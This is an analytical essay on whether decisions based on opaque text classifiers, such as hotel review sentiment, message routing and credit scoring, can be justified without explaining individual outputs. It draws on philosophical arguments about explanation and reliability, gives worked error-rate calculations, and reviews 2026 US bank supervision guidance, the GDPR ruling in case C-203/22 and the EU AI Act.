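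Many finance managers may want AI outputs that are easier to check. Davison reports that finance professionals in the IDC survey spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs. IDC's *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, an interim report prepared for Sage, concludes that leaders worry less about whether AI can produce an answer than about how easily they can validate and defend it. An explanation that helped someone make a decision may not be enough to defend it, but a firm can measure the effect on validation. It can give two groups of agents the same 200 messages, whose correct labels are known and some of which the classifier got wrong. Both groups see the classifier's label and confidence, and one group also sees highlights. If the group with highlights does not catch more errors, reject fewer correct labels or finish sooner,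 the highlights have not made checking easier.

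## Justification: what a manager needs in order to defend a decision

The justification of a decision is the grounds on which a person can defend it to someone entitled to ask, such as a customer, an auditor or a board. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether defending a decision based on a classifier's output requires explaining that output. The question is difficult partly because people who ask "why?" may want to know different things.

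### Three questions that "why?" can ask

Suppose a classifier labels this hotel review negative: "I had to go down to reception twice about the air conditioning, and it never worked." The software highlights "reception". A manager who asks "why?" could mean any of three questions:

- Why did the model give this label?
- Is the label right?
- Why was the guest unhappy?

The first question is about the classifier, and attribution methods and counterfactuals try to answer it. Anyone can answer the second by reading the review. The third is about the hotel, and the classifier has no information about the hotel beyond what guests write.

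People easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the third. Suppose "reception" tops the chain's chart of negative words, and the manager hires more receptionists. The word appears in 200 negative reviews, but in 150 of them the guest had gone to reception to report a fault in the room. The classifier has learned that guests who mention reception are often dissatisfied, which is true. The highlight is faithful and all 200 labels are correct, but hiring receptionists won't fix the faults that those 150 guests reported.

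Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. A readable model would not have prevented the manager's mistake. A word list that gives "reception" a weight of −0.9 is easy to follow, but it doesn't show that the problem was the air conditioning. The manager could have found that out by reading the 200 reviews, which takes about an hour. A trial of repairs at a few hotels could confirm it.

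### Explaining and justifying

An auditor may also ask whether it was reasonable to act on the score. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Their example is a man who donates blood because he fears he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

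They compare the defence of a model to an appeal in an American court, where the appeals judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, not what actually motivated the trial judge. In their view, LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but usually fail to, and they do not provide normative reasons either. A firm should instead justify how its system distributes benefits and harms. The hotel chain might argue, without citing the words in any guest's message, that urgent messages should go first, that the classifier finds most of them, and that every other guest still gets an answer within two days.

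An explanation is also not enough by itself. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donor organs that lowers a patient's chances of getting one if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less. A hotel rule that put all complaints in Portuguese last would be just as hard to defend, even though it is easy to explain.

Babic and colleagues mention a limit to the comparison with the courts in a footnote, where they say that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. The equivalent in a classifier is a pattern that no one would accept as grounds for a decision, such as a link between a guest's nationality and the queue. A firm therefore needs some assurance about what its classifier responds to. Counterfactual tests that change only the guest's nationality can provide part of that assurance without explaining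 any individual score.

### The argument against opaque models

The case for banning opaque models from important decisions can be set out in four steps:

1. A decision that seriously affects people has to be justified.
2. To justify a decision that rests on a model's output, someone must be able to say why the model gave that output.
3. For an opaque model, only post hoc explanations are available, and they cannot say this reliably.
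4. So no one should rest such a decision on an opaque model.

Few people dispute the first premise, but it limits the argument to decisions with serious effects. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) opposes black boxes for high-stakes decisions, where a single error may be too many, and lists online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which machine learning developed. The argument would therefore cover refusing credit based on news sentiment, but usually not a marketing campaign based on review sentiment. Message routing can be low-stakes or high-stakes, because most guests whose messages are misrouted lose only time, but a few are reporting something dangerous.

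Rudin defends the third premise on general grounds. She argues that an explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong in one case out of ten and the user can't tell which, they have little reason to trust it in the other nine.

An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still describe the wrong process. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated without it. Similarly, a word list could reproduce nearly all of BERT's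 labels by using "dirty" where BERT used "3 out of 10".

Other writers think this asks too much of explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that putting intelligibility ahead of completeness is broadly right. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) holds that approximations can give justified understanding to people who carefully define an explanation's limits and test its reliability. Rudin's objection is strongest against an explanation meant to represent the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "replacing 'dirty' with 'clean' moves this message to the other queue", can be exactly true while leaving out almost everything else about the model, and an agent can confirm it in seconds. The third premise is therefore convincing for unchecked highlights, but not for every statement about an opaque model.

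### Rudin's alternative

Rudin also makes an argument that does not depend on the second or third premise. A firm gains nothing by choosing a model that no one can read when a readable one is just as accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

Her main evidence again concerns COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates. The method behind such models searches for the one that minimises

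share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × size of the model

where the size is, for example, the number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

A short model leaves fewer chances for data entry errors. If clerks enter each factor incorrectly 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake. A short model also makes it easier to take into account facts it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A hotel agent has a similar problem when a guest with an opaque score of 0.73 mentions an earlier complaint. The agent can't tell how much the complaint has already lowered the score, or how much more weight to give it.

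Rudin's experience supports her claim that readability can improve accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s and included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Its most accurate models were small and had meaningful inputs.

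Rudin's claim may not carry over to text, because she makes it mainly for structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Unlike a count of previous arrests, a word like "bad" can mean different things in different reviews. The New York project did use text from tickets, but only as one of several sources of evidence for predicting equipment failures. In sentiment analysis, the model has to predict the meaning of the text itself. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where developers can build them, but consider this difficult for text and images.

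In the fairest comparison available, on film reviews, the best readable model made about three more errors per hundred reviews than RoBERTa. Rudin's claim therefore does not fully hold for sentiment, although many firms could accept a loss this small. She also makes a weaker proposal, which applies to text unchanged, that an organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A hotel chain can test a weighted word list on the same labelled reviews as BERT. Until it does, its manager has no basis for claiming that accuracy required an opaque model.

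### Reliability as a justification

The argument's main opponents reject its second premise. People take paracetamol for pain although, as Babic and colleagues point out, researchers still do not fully understand how it works. They are justified in taking it because there is evidence that it is safe and effective, and institutions check this evidence.

The philosopher Alex John London applied this reasoning to medical AI in 2019. He argued that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain harms patients (recounted in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*). In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes this as a consistency argument that hospitals should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

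Reliabilism, the underlying theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a novice and an expert birdwatcher who both correctly name a bird. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert can't describe the mental steps that led to it. A manager who relies on a well-tested classifier is in a similar position to someone who relies on the expert.

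Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this into "computational reliabilism". They take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. A hotel chain could apply them as follows:

- **Verification and validation.** The chain compares the classifier's labels with those that people gave to reviews it was not trained on.
- **Robustness analysis.** An engineer checks whether the results survive retraining and rewording, or are an accident of one particular model.
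- **History of use.** The chain records where this classifier and similar ones have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experienced service staff judge whether the wording of a message is a sensible guide to its urgency.

The last indicator rules out some systems that would pass an accuracy test. Buijsman's example is a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. It might score well on some dataset, but experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

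Durán and Jongsma also argue that the demand for transparency applies to the tools meant to satisfy it. If a second program is supposed to reveal how the first one works, the user needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a serious problem for SHAP, but not for Rudin's readable models, which need no second program.

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justification or preventing discrimination, and that they can often pursue that purpose directly. For example, to check for discrimination, the hotel chain can take urgent messages from guests of different nationalities and compare how many reached the fast queue. An explanation of one score would be a poor substitute for this comparison.

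Durán and Jongsma argue that a program's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result, but that acting on it needs further justification. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others, who also believe the warning, would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Likewise, a manager may have excellent evidence that 29% of reviews are negative and still have to defend spending the budget on new beds instead of more staff.

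### Are people any more transparent?

A related argument is that human judgement is opaque too. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the version that Zerilli, Knott and colleagues published in 2019. They argue that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, so it is a mistake to insist that the systems be more transparent. The first claim is supported by people's frequent habit of producing reasons after the fact. For example, an agent who leaves a message until the next day may sincerely cite its mild tone when the real cause was that the shift was about to end.

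Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported in Young 2022). But Hill rejects the double standard argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

There are good reasons to hold a classifier to a higher standard than a human agent, even if its workings are no more hidden than the agent's. One agent's prejudice affects only the messages that agent reads, while a fault in the classifier affects all of them. A guest can also give an agent new information and ask for another decision. Buijsman points out that other people can examine an agent's stated reason and disagree with it, even if it was not the real cause of the decision.

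Still, the argument is a useful reminder that the hotel chain should compare the classifier with the staff it has, not with an ideal employee. The chain can give 200 old messages to both its agents and the classifier, and have a panel of senior staff decide which were urgent. If the agents miss 30 urgent messages and the classifier misses 12, the manager has a reason to use the classifier that doesn't depend on knowing how it or the agents reach their decisions.

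### What a good test record can miss

A model that is reliable in one setting may not be reliable in another. Smart and colleagues cite the dragonfly, which finds water by the way its surface polarises light. This usually works well, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so a dragonfly can mistake a pool of oil for water and get stuck. They advise anyone who relies on a model to watch for changes in the population it serves, and note that even a change in how common each label is can reduce accuracy. A hotel classifier tested on business travellers' reviews may do worse when a resort opens and families start reviewing its swimming pool.

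A test can also miss a shortcut if the test data contain it too. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. If sicker patients were more often X-rayed with that machine, the network could score well at the same hospital without recognising the disease. Rudin thinks that a readable model, or even a post hoc explanation of the network, would have exposed the problem.

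That is a notable concession from a critic of such explanations. Defenders of reliability can reply that a robustness check would also find the shortcut, but someone first has to think of deleting "portable" or "3 out of 10", and they may get that idea from a highlight.

Buijsman also points out that a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one study, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the model, so they were right only 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without advice. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate model made worse decisions and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one. A firm that wants to justify a decision by reliability should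 therefore test the whole procedure, including the people in it. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results once people's use of it is taken into account, concern for results gives no reason to reject it.

Smart and colleagues argue that a decision with serious consequences for a person needs moral justification, which requires that the person can contest it and that someone is accountable for it. Buijsman cites Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means knowing enough to pursue their goals under a set of rules and to get mistakes corrected. A guest who is told only that "our system is right 94% of the time" doesn't learn the reasons for the decision and so can't contest them. These arguments are much stronger when the decision concerns one guest than when it concerns a total over thousands of reviews.

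### Ten thousand reviews

Suppose the classifier flags 3,000 of June's 10,000 reviews as negative. The chain has decided in advance to commission an outside assessment of its service if more than 27% of reviews are negative. The manager can't simply compare 30% with 27%, because the classifier misses some negative reviews and flags some that aren't.

In January, staff labelled 1,000 reviews by hand, 300 of which were negative. The classifier flagged 90% of the negative ones (its sensitivity) and left 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If *p* is the true share of negative reviews, then

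flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For June, this is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.85, or 29.4%, so about 2,941 reviews were negative. The classifier caught 2,647 of them and wrongly flagged 353 others, for a total of 3,000 flagged reviews.

The sensitivity and specificity are uncertain because the January sample was limited. Allowing for this, the true share is probably between 27.5% and 31.3%. The whole range is above 27%, so the manager can justify commissioning the service review without explaining individual predictions. The manager can cite the rule, the count, the error rates and the calculation, all of which an auditor can check.

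This depends on the error rates staying the same in June. Suppose that in May the hotels added the question "What could we improve?" to their review form, and satisfied guests began to list small complaints. If this reduced the specificity to 0.90, the estimated share of negative reviews would be 0.20 / 0.80, or only 25.0%. The flagged share would still be 30%, but the manager could no longer justify an outside review.

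It could also make a real change indistinguishable from an apparent one. If the classifier flagged 26.25% of reviews in April, when the specificity was still 0.95, the true share was 25.0%. The rise to 30% in June would then mean either that the share of dissatisfied guests had risen by 4.4 percentage points or that only the form had changed.

To find out which, staff can label about 400 randomly chosen June reviews. Roughly 300 of them will not be negative. The classifier should wrongly flag about 15 of these if its specificity is still 0.95, and about 30 if it has fallen to 0.90. The manager needs this new sample to know whether the classifier has got worse. If it has, highlights might help an engineer work out why.

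A manager cannot tell from the corrected share which reviews have the wrong label, why guests were dissatisfied, or what would help. The share may not represent guests who never write reviews, and a manager can use it to compare hotels fairly only if the error rates are similar at each.

The same correction makes a readable model, such as a word list, more attractive for estimating totals. Even if the word list makes more errors, a firm that knows the error rates can correct the total for them, although the resulting range will be wider.

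### One guest's message

Suppose a guest's message about a broken door lock waited nine days in the ordinary queue. The chain receives 10,000 messages, 200 of them urgent, and its routing classifier has the same error rates as before. It sends 180 urgent messages and 490 others to experienced agents. The remaining 9,330 messages go to the ordinary queue, including 20 urgent ones, or about 1 in 470.

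These figures may justify having the system, since experienced agents read 670 messages instead of 10,000 and still see nine out of ten urgent ones. But the guest with the broken lock sent one of the 20 urgent messages the system missed, and wants to know why the chain handled it that way, which these figures don't explain. Smart and colleagues make the same point about prisoners: a model may give an accurate rate of re-arrest for a group of 10,000 but cannot explain why a particular person is likely to be re-arrested.

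Explaining the score would not help the guest much either. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, such as "the polite opening raised your score", would describe the mistake without justifying it. The manager has to defend a procedure that could leave an urgent message unread for nine days because of a wrong score.

Buijsman proposes designing the procedure so that a person can explain the decision without referring to the model. One of his examples, taken from Zerilli and colleagues, is a health insurer whose software scores incoming claims. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without the software and pays many of them too. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it. Only the software's reliability justifies the automatic payments, but the people who receive them are unlikely to object.

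The hotel chain could use the classifier to move messages up the queue while guaranteeing that an agent reads every message within a day. A guest whose message received a low priority would then wait hours instead of days, and the agent who read it could explain what happened next. A bank could use a classifier to select news items for a credit officer to read. The officer would base the decision on the reported facts, such as a missed bond payment, and give those as the reasons. Both arrangements require more reading than full automation, and they work only if the employee judges independently. If an officer refuses credit because an item came with a score of 0.08 and then looks for a supporting fact, the stated reason is another post hoc explanation.

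The manager therefore needs different records for the two kinds of decision.

| | Total over 10,000 reviews | One guest's message |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The 27% limit, who set it and why | The routing threshold, the longest permitted wait and the reasons for both |
| Whether the output was right | The hand-labelled sample, the error rates and the corrected share with its range | An agent's own reading of the message, with reasons |
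| Changed conditions | The date and result of the latest sample | The score, the model version and the time an agent first read the message |
| Shortcuts | Error rates by hotel and language, and results with star ratings removed | The result of running the message again with a suspect detail changed |
| Alternatives | The accuracy of a readable model on the same sample | How often agents without the classifier miss urgent messages |
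| Correction | Who can withdraw the figure if a new sample contradicts it | How the guest can object, and who can overrule the result |

Most of this is easy to collect at the time but hard to reconstruct a year later, when the firm may have retrained the model and changed the form. The rule especially needs a date, to show whether it was set before the result was known. Babic and colleagues describe a clinic that treats the sickest patients first, finds that the result is racially unbalanced, and switches to treating the poorest first. The final totals may look fair, but the clinic still has to disclose and defend the switch. A manager who sets the limit at 27% after seeing a result of 29.4% also has to disclose and defend that choice, however accurate the classifier is.

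## Legal and supervisory duties to explain

Most sentiment analysis for products and marketing triggers no specific legal duty to explain. A hotel chain's board may want reasons when the chain counts complaints about breakfast or chooses which customers get a discount, but the rules below usually do not apply. They concern decisions with more serious effects. Supervisors can ask a bank how it checks the model that scores news about its borrowers, and people in the EU can ask for an explanation of some decisions about themselves, such as a refusal of credit.

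The guest whose message about a broken door lock waited nine days probably has no such right. The software only determined when an agent would read the message. EU law generally reserves these rights for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and a late reply rarely has such effects.

### American bank supervision

In April 2026, three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), revised their joint guidance on model risk. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7 from 2011.

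The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

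The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It leaves out simple arithmetic, and also generative and agentic AI (agentic systems carry out tasks as well as producing text), because the agencies consider these new and fast-changing. A bank could therefore score the same news item in three ways, only one of which the guidance clearly covers:

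- A fine-tuned BERT classifier is covered.
- A chatbot that answers the question "Is this good or bad news for the company?" is not covered.
- A hand-compiled word list that subtracts negative words from positive ones is arguably simple arithmetic, and so not covered either.

Whether the guidance covers a tool therefore depends little on how hard the tool is to explain, since the chatbot is at least as opaque as BERT. The agencies still expect a bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance.

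To validate a covered model, a bank assesses whether its design is sound, compares its outputs with real outcomes, and monitors whether it keeps working as conditions change. The agencies mention interpretability in their guidance on assessing design, where they note that examining a model's theory may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

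Suppose a large bank uses BERT to pick out companies whose loans need a closer look. To assess the design, a validator could remove company names from the news items and see whether the scores change, or score the same items with a word list and study where the two methods disagree. To assess outcomes, the validator could check whether the flagged companies later missed payments more often than the rest. The bank would repeat these checks after changing news suppliers. None of these checks requires explaining any single score, so the guidance is consistent with the view that a good test record can justify relying on an opaque model.

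How closely a bank should check a model depends on the model's purpose and the importance of the decisions it affects. The same classifier needs little scrutiny if it selects articles for a staff newsletter, but far more if it affects lending limits. The agencies also warn that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, for example if a credit officer treats a sentiment score as a probability of default. A bank still needs to validate a classifier it buys from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code and training data secret.

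The OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies would "in the near future" request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June, however, that examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the agencies' exclusion of agentic AI from their guidance.

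In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. (Following an executive order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence".) The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure rather than to how sophisticated the technology is. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying the risk of a particular use, and notes that the framework sets no new requirements. A bank that scores news with a chatbot can therefore expect questions about explainability, but has no fixed standard for a sufficient explanation.

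Borrowers' right to an explanation comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not from the guidance. The Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, whatever kind of model the lender used. Under the regulation that implements the Act, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

### Trading some explainability for performance

Supervisors elsewhere face the same problem. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio et al., 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the US. Most did not mention explainability but implied it, for example by requiring managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it.

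The American documents in the review included a 2021 OCC handbook that addressed explainability directly. When a model's design was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026, after the review, and the new guidance is less demanding because it presents interpretability measures only as an option.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define *explainability* as how well someone can explain a model's output, and *interpretability* as how well a person can understand the model's inner workings. They acknowledge that the US standards agency NIST uses the words almost the other way round, so a bank should check what a supervisor means by either. By their definitions, BERT has very little interpretability but may be somewhat explainable. They do not think a supervisor can always say yes or no to whether a model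 is explainable.

They list five limits of explanation methods:

- An explanation may misrepresent the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can change the explanation drastically.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population or another dataset.
- No universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

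The experiments on BERT support most of this list, though the fourth limit is not absolute. A bank can plant a shortcut in its own training data and check whether a method finds it, so it knows the correct answer for at least some test cases.

An explanation can easily look more exact than it is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. SHAP measures contributions relative to a baseline, so these percentages mean little unless the customer knows which baseline the insurer used. Percentages also stop making sense when contributions have opposite signs. In "not bad", the Shapley values were +1.4 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", which the insurer's format would report as impacts of 140% and −40%.

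Existing guidelines also require closer checks on riskier models, and a lack of explainability can itself raise the risk rating, so the models that are hardest to explain can face the strongest demands for explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors first ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two in a range of conditions. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could allow it even if it does not fully meet the explainability standard.

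They would require the shortfall in explainability to be limited, and would make permission depend on how risky the use is. The firm might have to test often whether outputs stay consistent, improve its data controls, keep people in charge, and be ready to stop using the model quickly. For calculating the capital a bank must hold against losses, they suggest allowing complex models only for certain exposures, or limiting how far such a model can reduce the requirement.

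For sentiment analysis, the hard part is showing that the complex model is clearly better. In the comparison on film reviews, RoBERTa made about three fewer errors per hundred than the best readable model. For a bank with 200 labelled news items, that would mean six or seven fewer errors, which could easily be chance. The bank would need a much larger test set to show that the difference is real.

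One proposed safeguard is an automatic "circuit breaker" that would, for example, stop a news classifier when it labels half of all items negative. This might catch a fault, but it would also switch the classifier off during a real financial crisis.

### What Europeans can ask about automated decisions

A refused customer needs a shorter explanation than the test results supervisors can study at length, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what it should contain. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the judgment in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic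 involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and the court that had to enforce the finding asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A person could not work out how BERT used their data from a file of its 110 million parameters. The same problem applies to readable models. A refused loan applicant would learn very little about the decision even if the lender disclosed all 10,000 word weights in its model.

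The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. Suppose a lender requires 600 points for a loan. An applicant gets 300 for income, 250 for payment history and 35 out of 100 for a written statement, which BERT gave a 0.35 probability of positive sentiment. The total is 585, so the software refuses the loan.

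The lender can explain most of this exactly, because the points add up. It can tell the applicant that the statement earned 35 points and that 50 would have been enough. If the applicant asks why the statement earned only 35, the lender can try other wordings. For example, replacing "I fell behind on my rent" with "I was briefly late with my rent" might raise the probability to 0.52 and the total to 602.

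A true counterfactual can still leave out too much. The lender could correctly tell the applicant that 15 more points for income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that software had judged the tone of the statement. The applicant would then not know that the lender had used the statement at all. Counterfactuals therefore work best as an addition to a description of the procedure, and the Court did not present them as a substitute for it.

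The lender may worry that applicants will learn which phrases score well. If it regards such details as a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the lender's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot automatically exclude the right of access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Two limits on this right matter for sentiment analysis. It belongs to individuals, so a company that is refused credit because of bad press generally cannot use it. It also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender cannot always avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

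### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places much heavier duties on "high-risk" systems than on most others. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as fields where stand-alone software can be high-risk. Essential services include credit for individuals, so the lender's system above would be covered. A classifier that scores hotel reviews or news about companies would normally not be covered, but one that scores employees' messages to help decide promotions probably would be, because the employment category includes evaluating staff.

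Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a list of the words that influenced each decision.

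These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation when a firm bases a decision on the output of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. The Article 86 right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

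The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper its right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether a refused applicant can use it yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Also, for most high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, the amended Article 111 makes the Act binding on their operators only if the design later changes significantly.

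A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 for a refusal in 2026. The applicant could reply that EU lawmakers postponed the technical duties but chose not to postpone the right to an explanation. I find the lender's argument stronger for existing systems, but no court has settled the question. A court may also have to decide whether fine-tuning BERT on new data counts as a significant change in design.

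Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. On that reading, the ban covers software that detects irritation in a call centre agent's voice but not a classifier that analyses the text of staff emails or surveys. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a text classifier outside the ban can still be high-risk if a firm uses it to evaluate individual employees.

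Some duties require disclosing that AI is involved but not explaining its output. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that the Act's transparency rules now apply to AI that interacts directly with people and to permitted emotion recognition. For example, the company that supplies a hotel's chatbot must design it so that guests know they are writing to an AI system, but these rules do not entitle guests to an explanation of how the chatbot sorted their complaint.

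### Whether explanation methods can meet these duties

A bank can meet the American guidance with the methods it already has. Validators use explanations to look for faults, so an explanation method that is sometimes wrong can still be useful. If SHAP highlights a company's name, the validator removes the name, reruns the classifier and records the result in the file. The bank can also rely on benchmarking and on comparing predictions with actual outcomes, neither of which involves explanation methods.

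The refused European applicant is harder to satisfy, because the Court asked for the principles the company *actually* applied, so the explanation must be faithful to the model's calculation. A chatbot's explanation of BERT's score cannot meet this requirement, since the chatbot has no access to that calculation. Highlighted words might meet it, but the lender would have to test them first. A list of the data used, the points assigned to each item and a few tested changes of wording comes closest. The lender also has to keep the version of the model that made the decision, because a retrained one may respond to different words.

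The easiest way to comply with Article 86 is to have an employee decide independently, as in the insurance example, and also explain the software's part in the decision. If the employee simply follows the score, the score becomes the main element of the decision, and the lender again has to explain it.

Explanation methods have their weakest record in supporting oversight under Article 14. In the experiment with beer and book reviews, highlighted words did not significantly improve on a confidence score alone. An overseer is better equipped with well-tested confidence scores, a regular sample of cases to read and the authority to reverse a result than with highlighted words alone.

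A lender can also comply fully and still make a decision that is hard to defend. The applicant in the example would receive a letter stating that the loan would have been approved if the statement had said "briefly late with my rent" instead of "fell behind on my rent". The letter would be accurate, short and easy to check, but it would also give the applicant a strong argument for an appeal, because both phrases could describe the same missed payment. A lender unwilling to send such a letter should stop scoring the statement.
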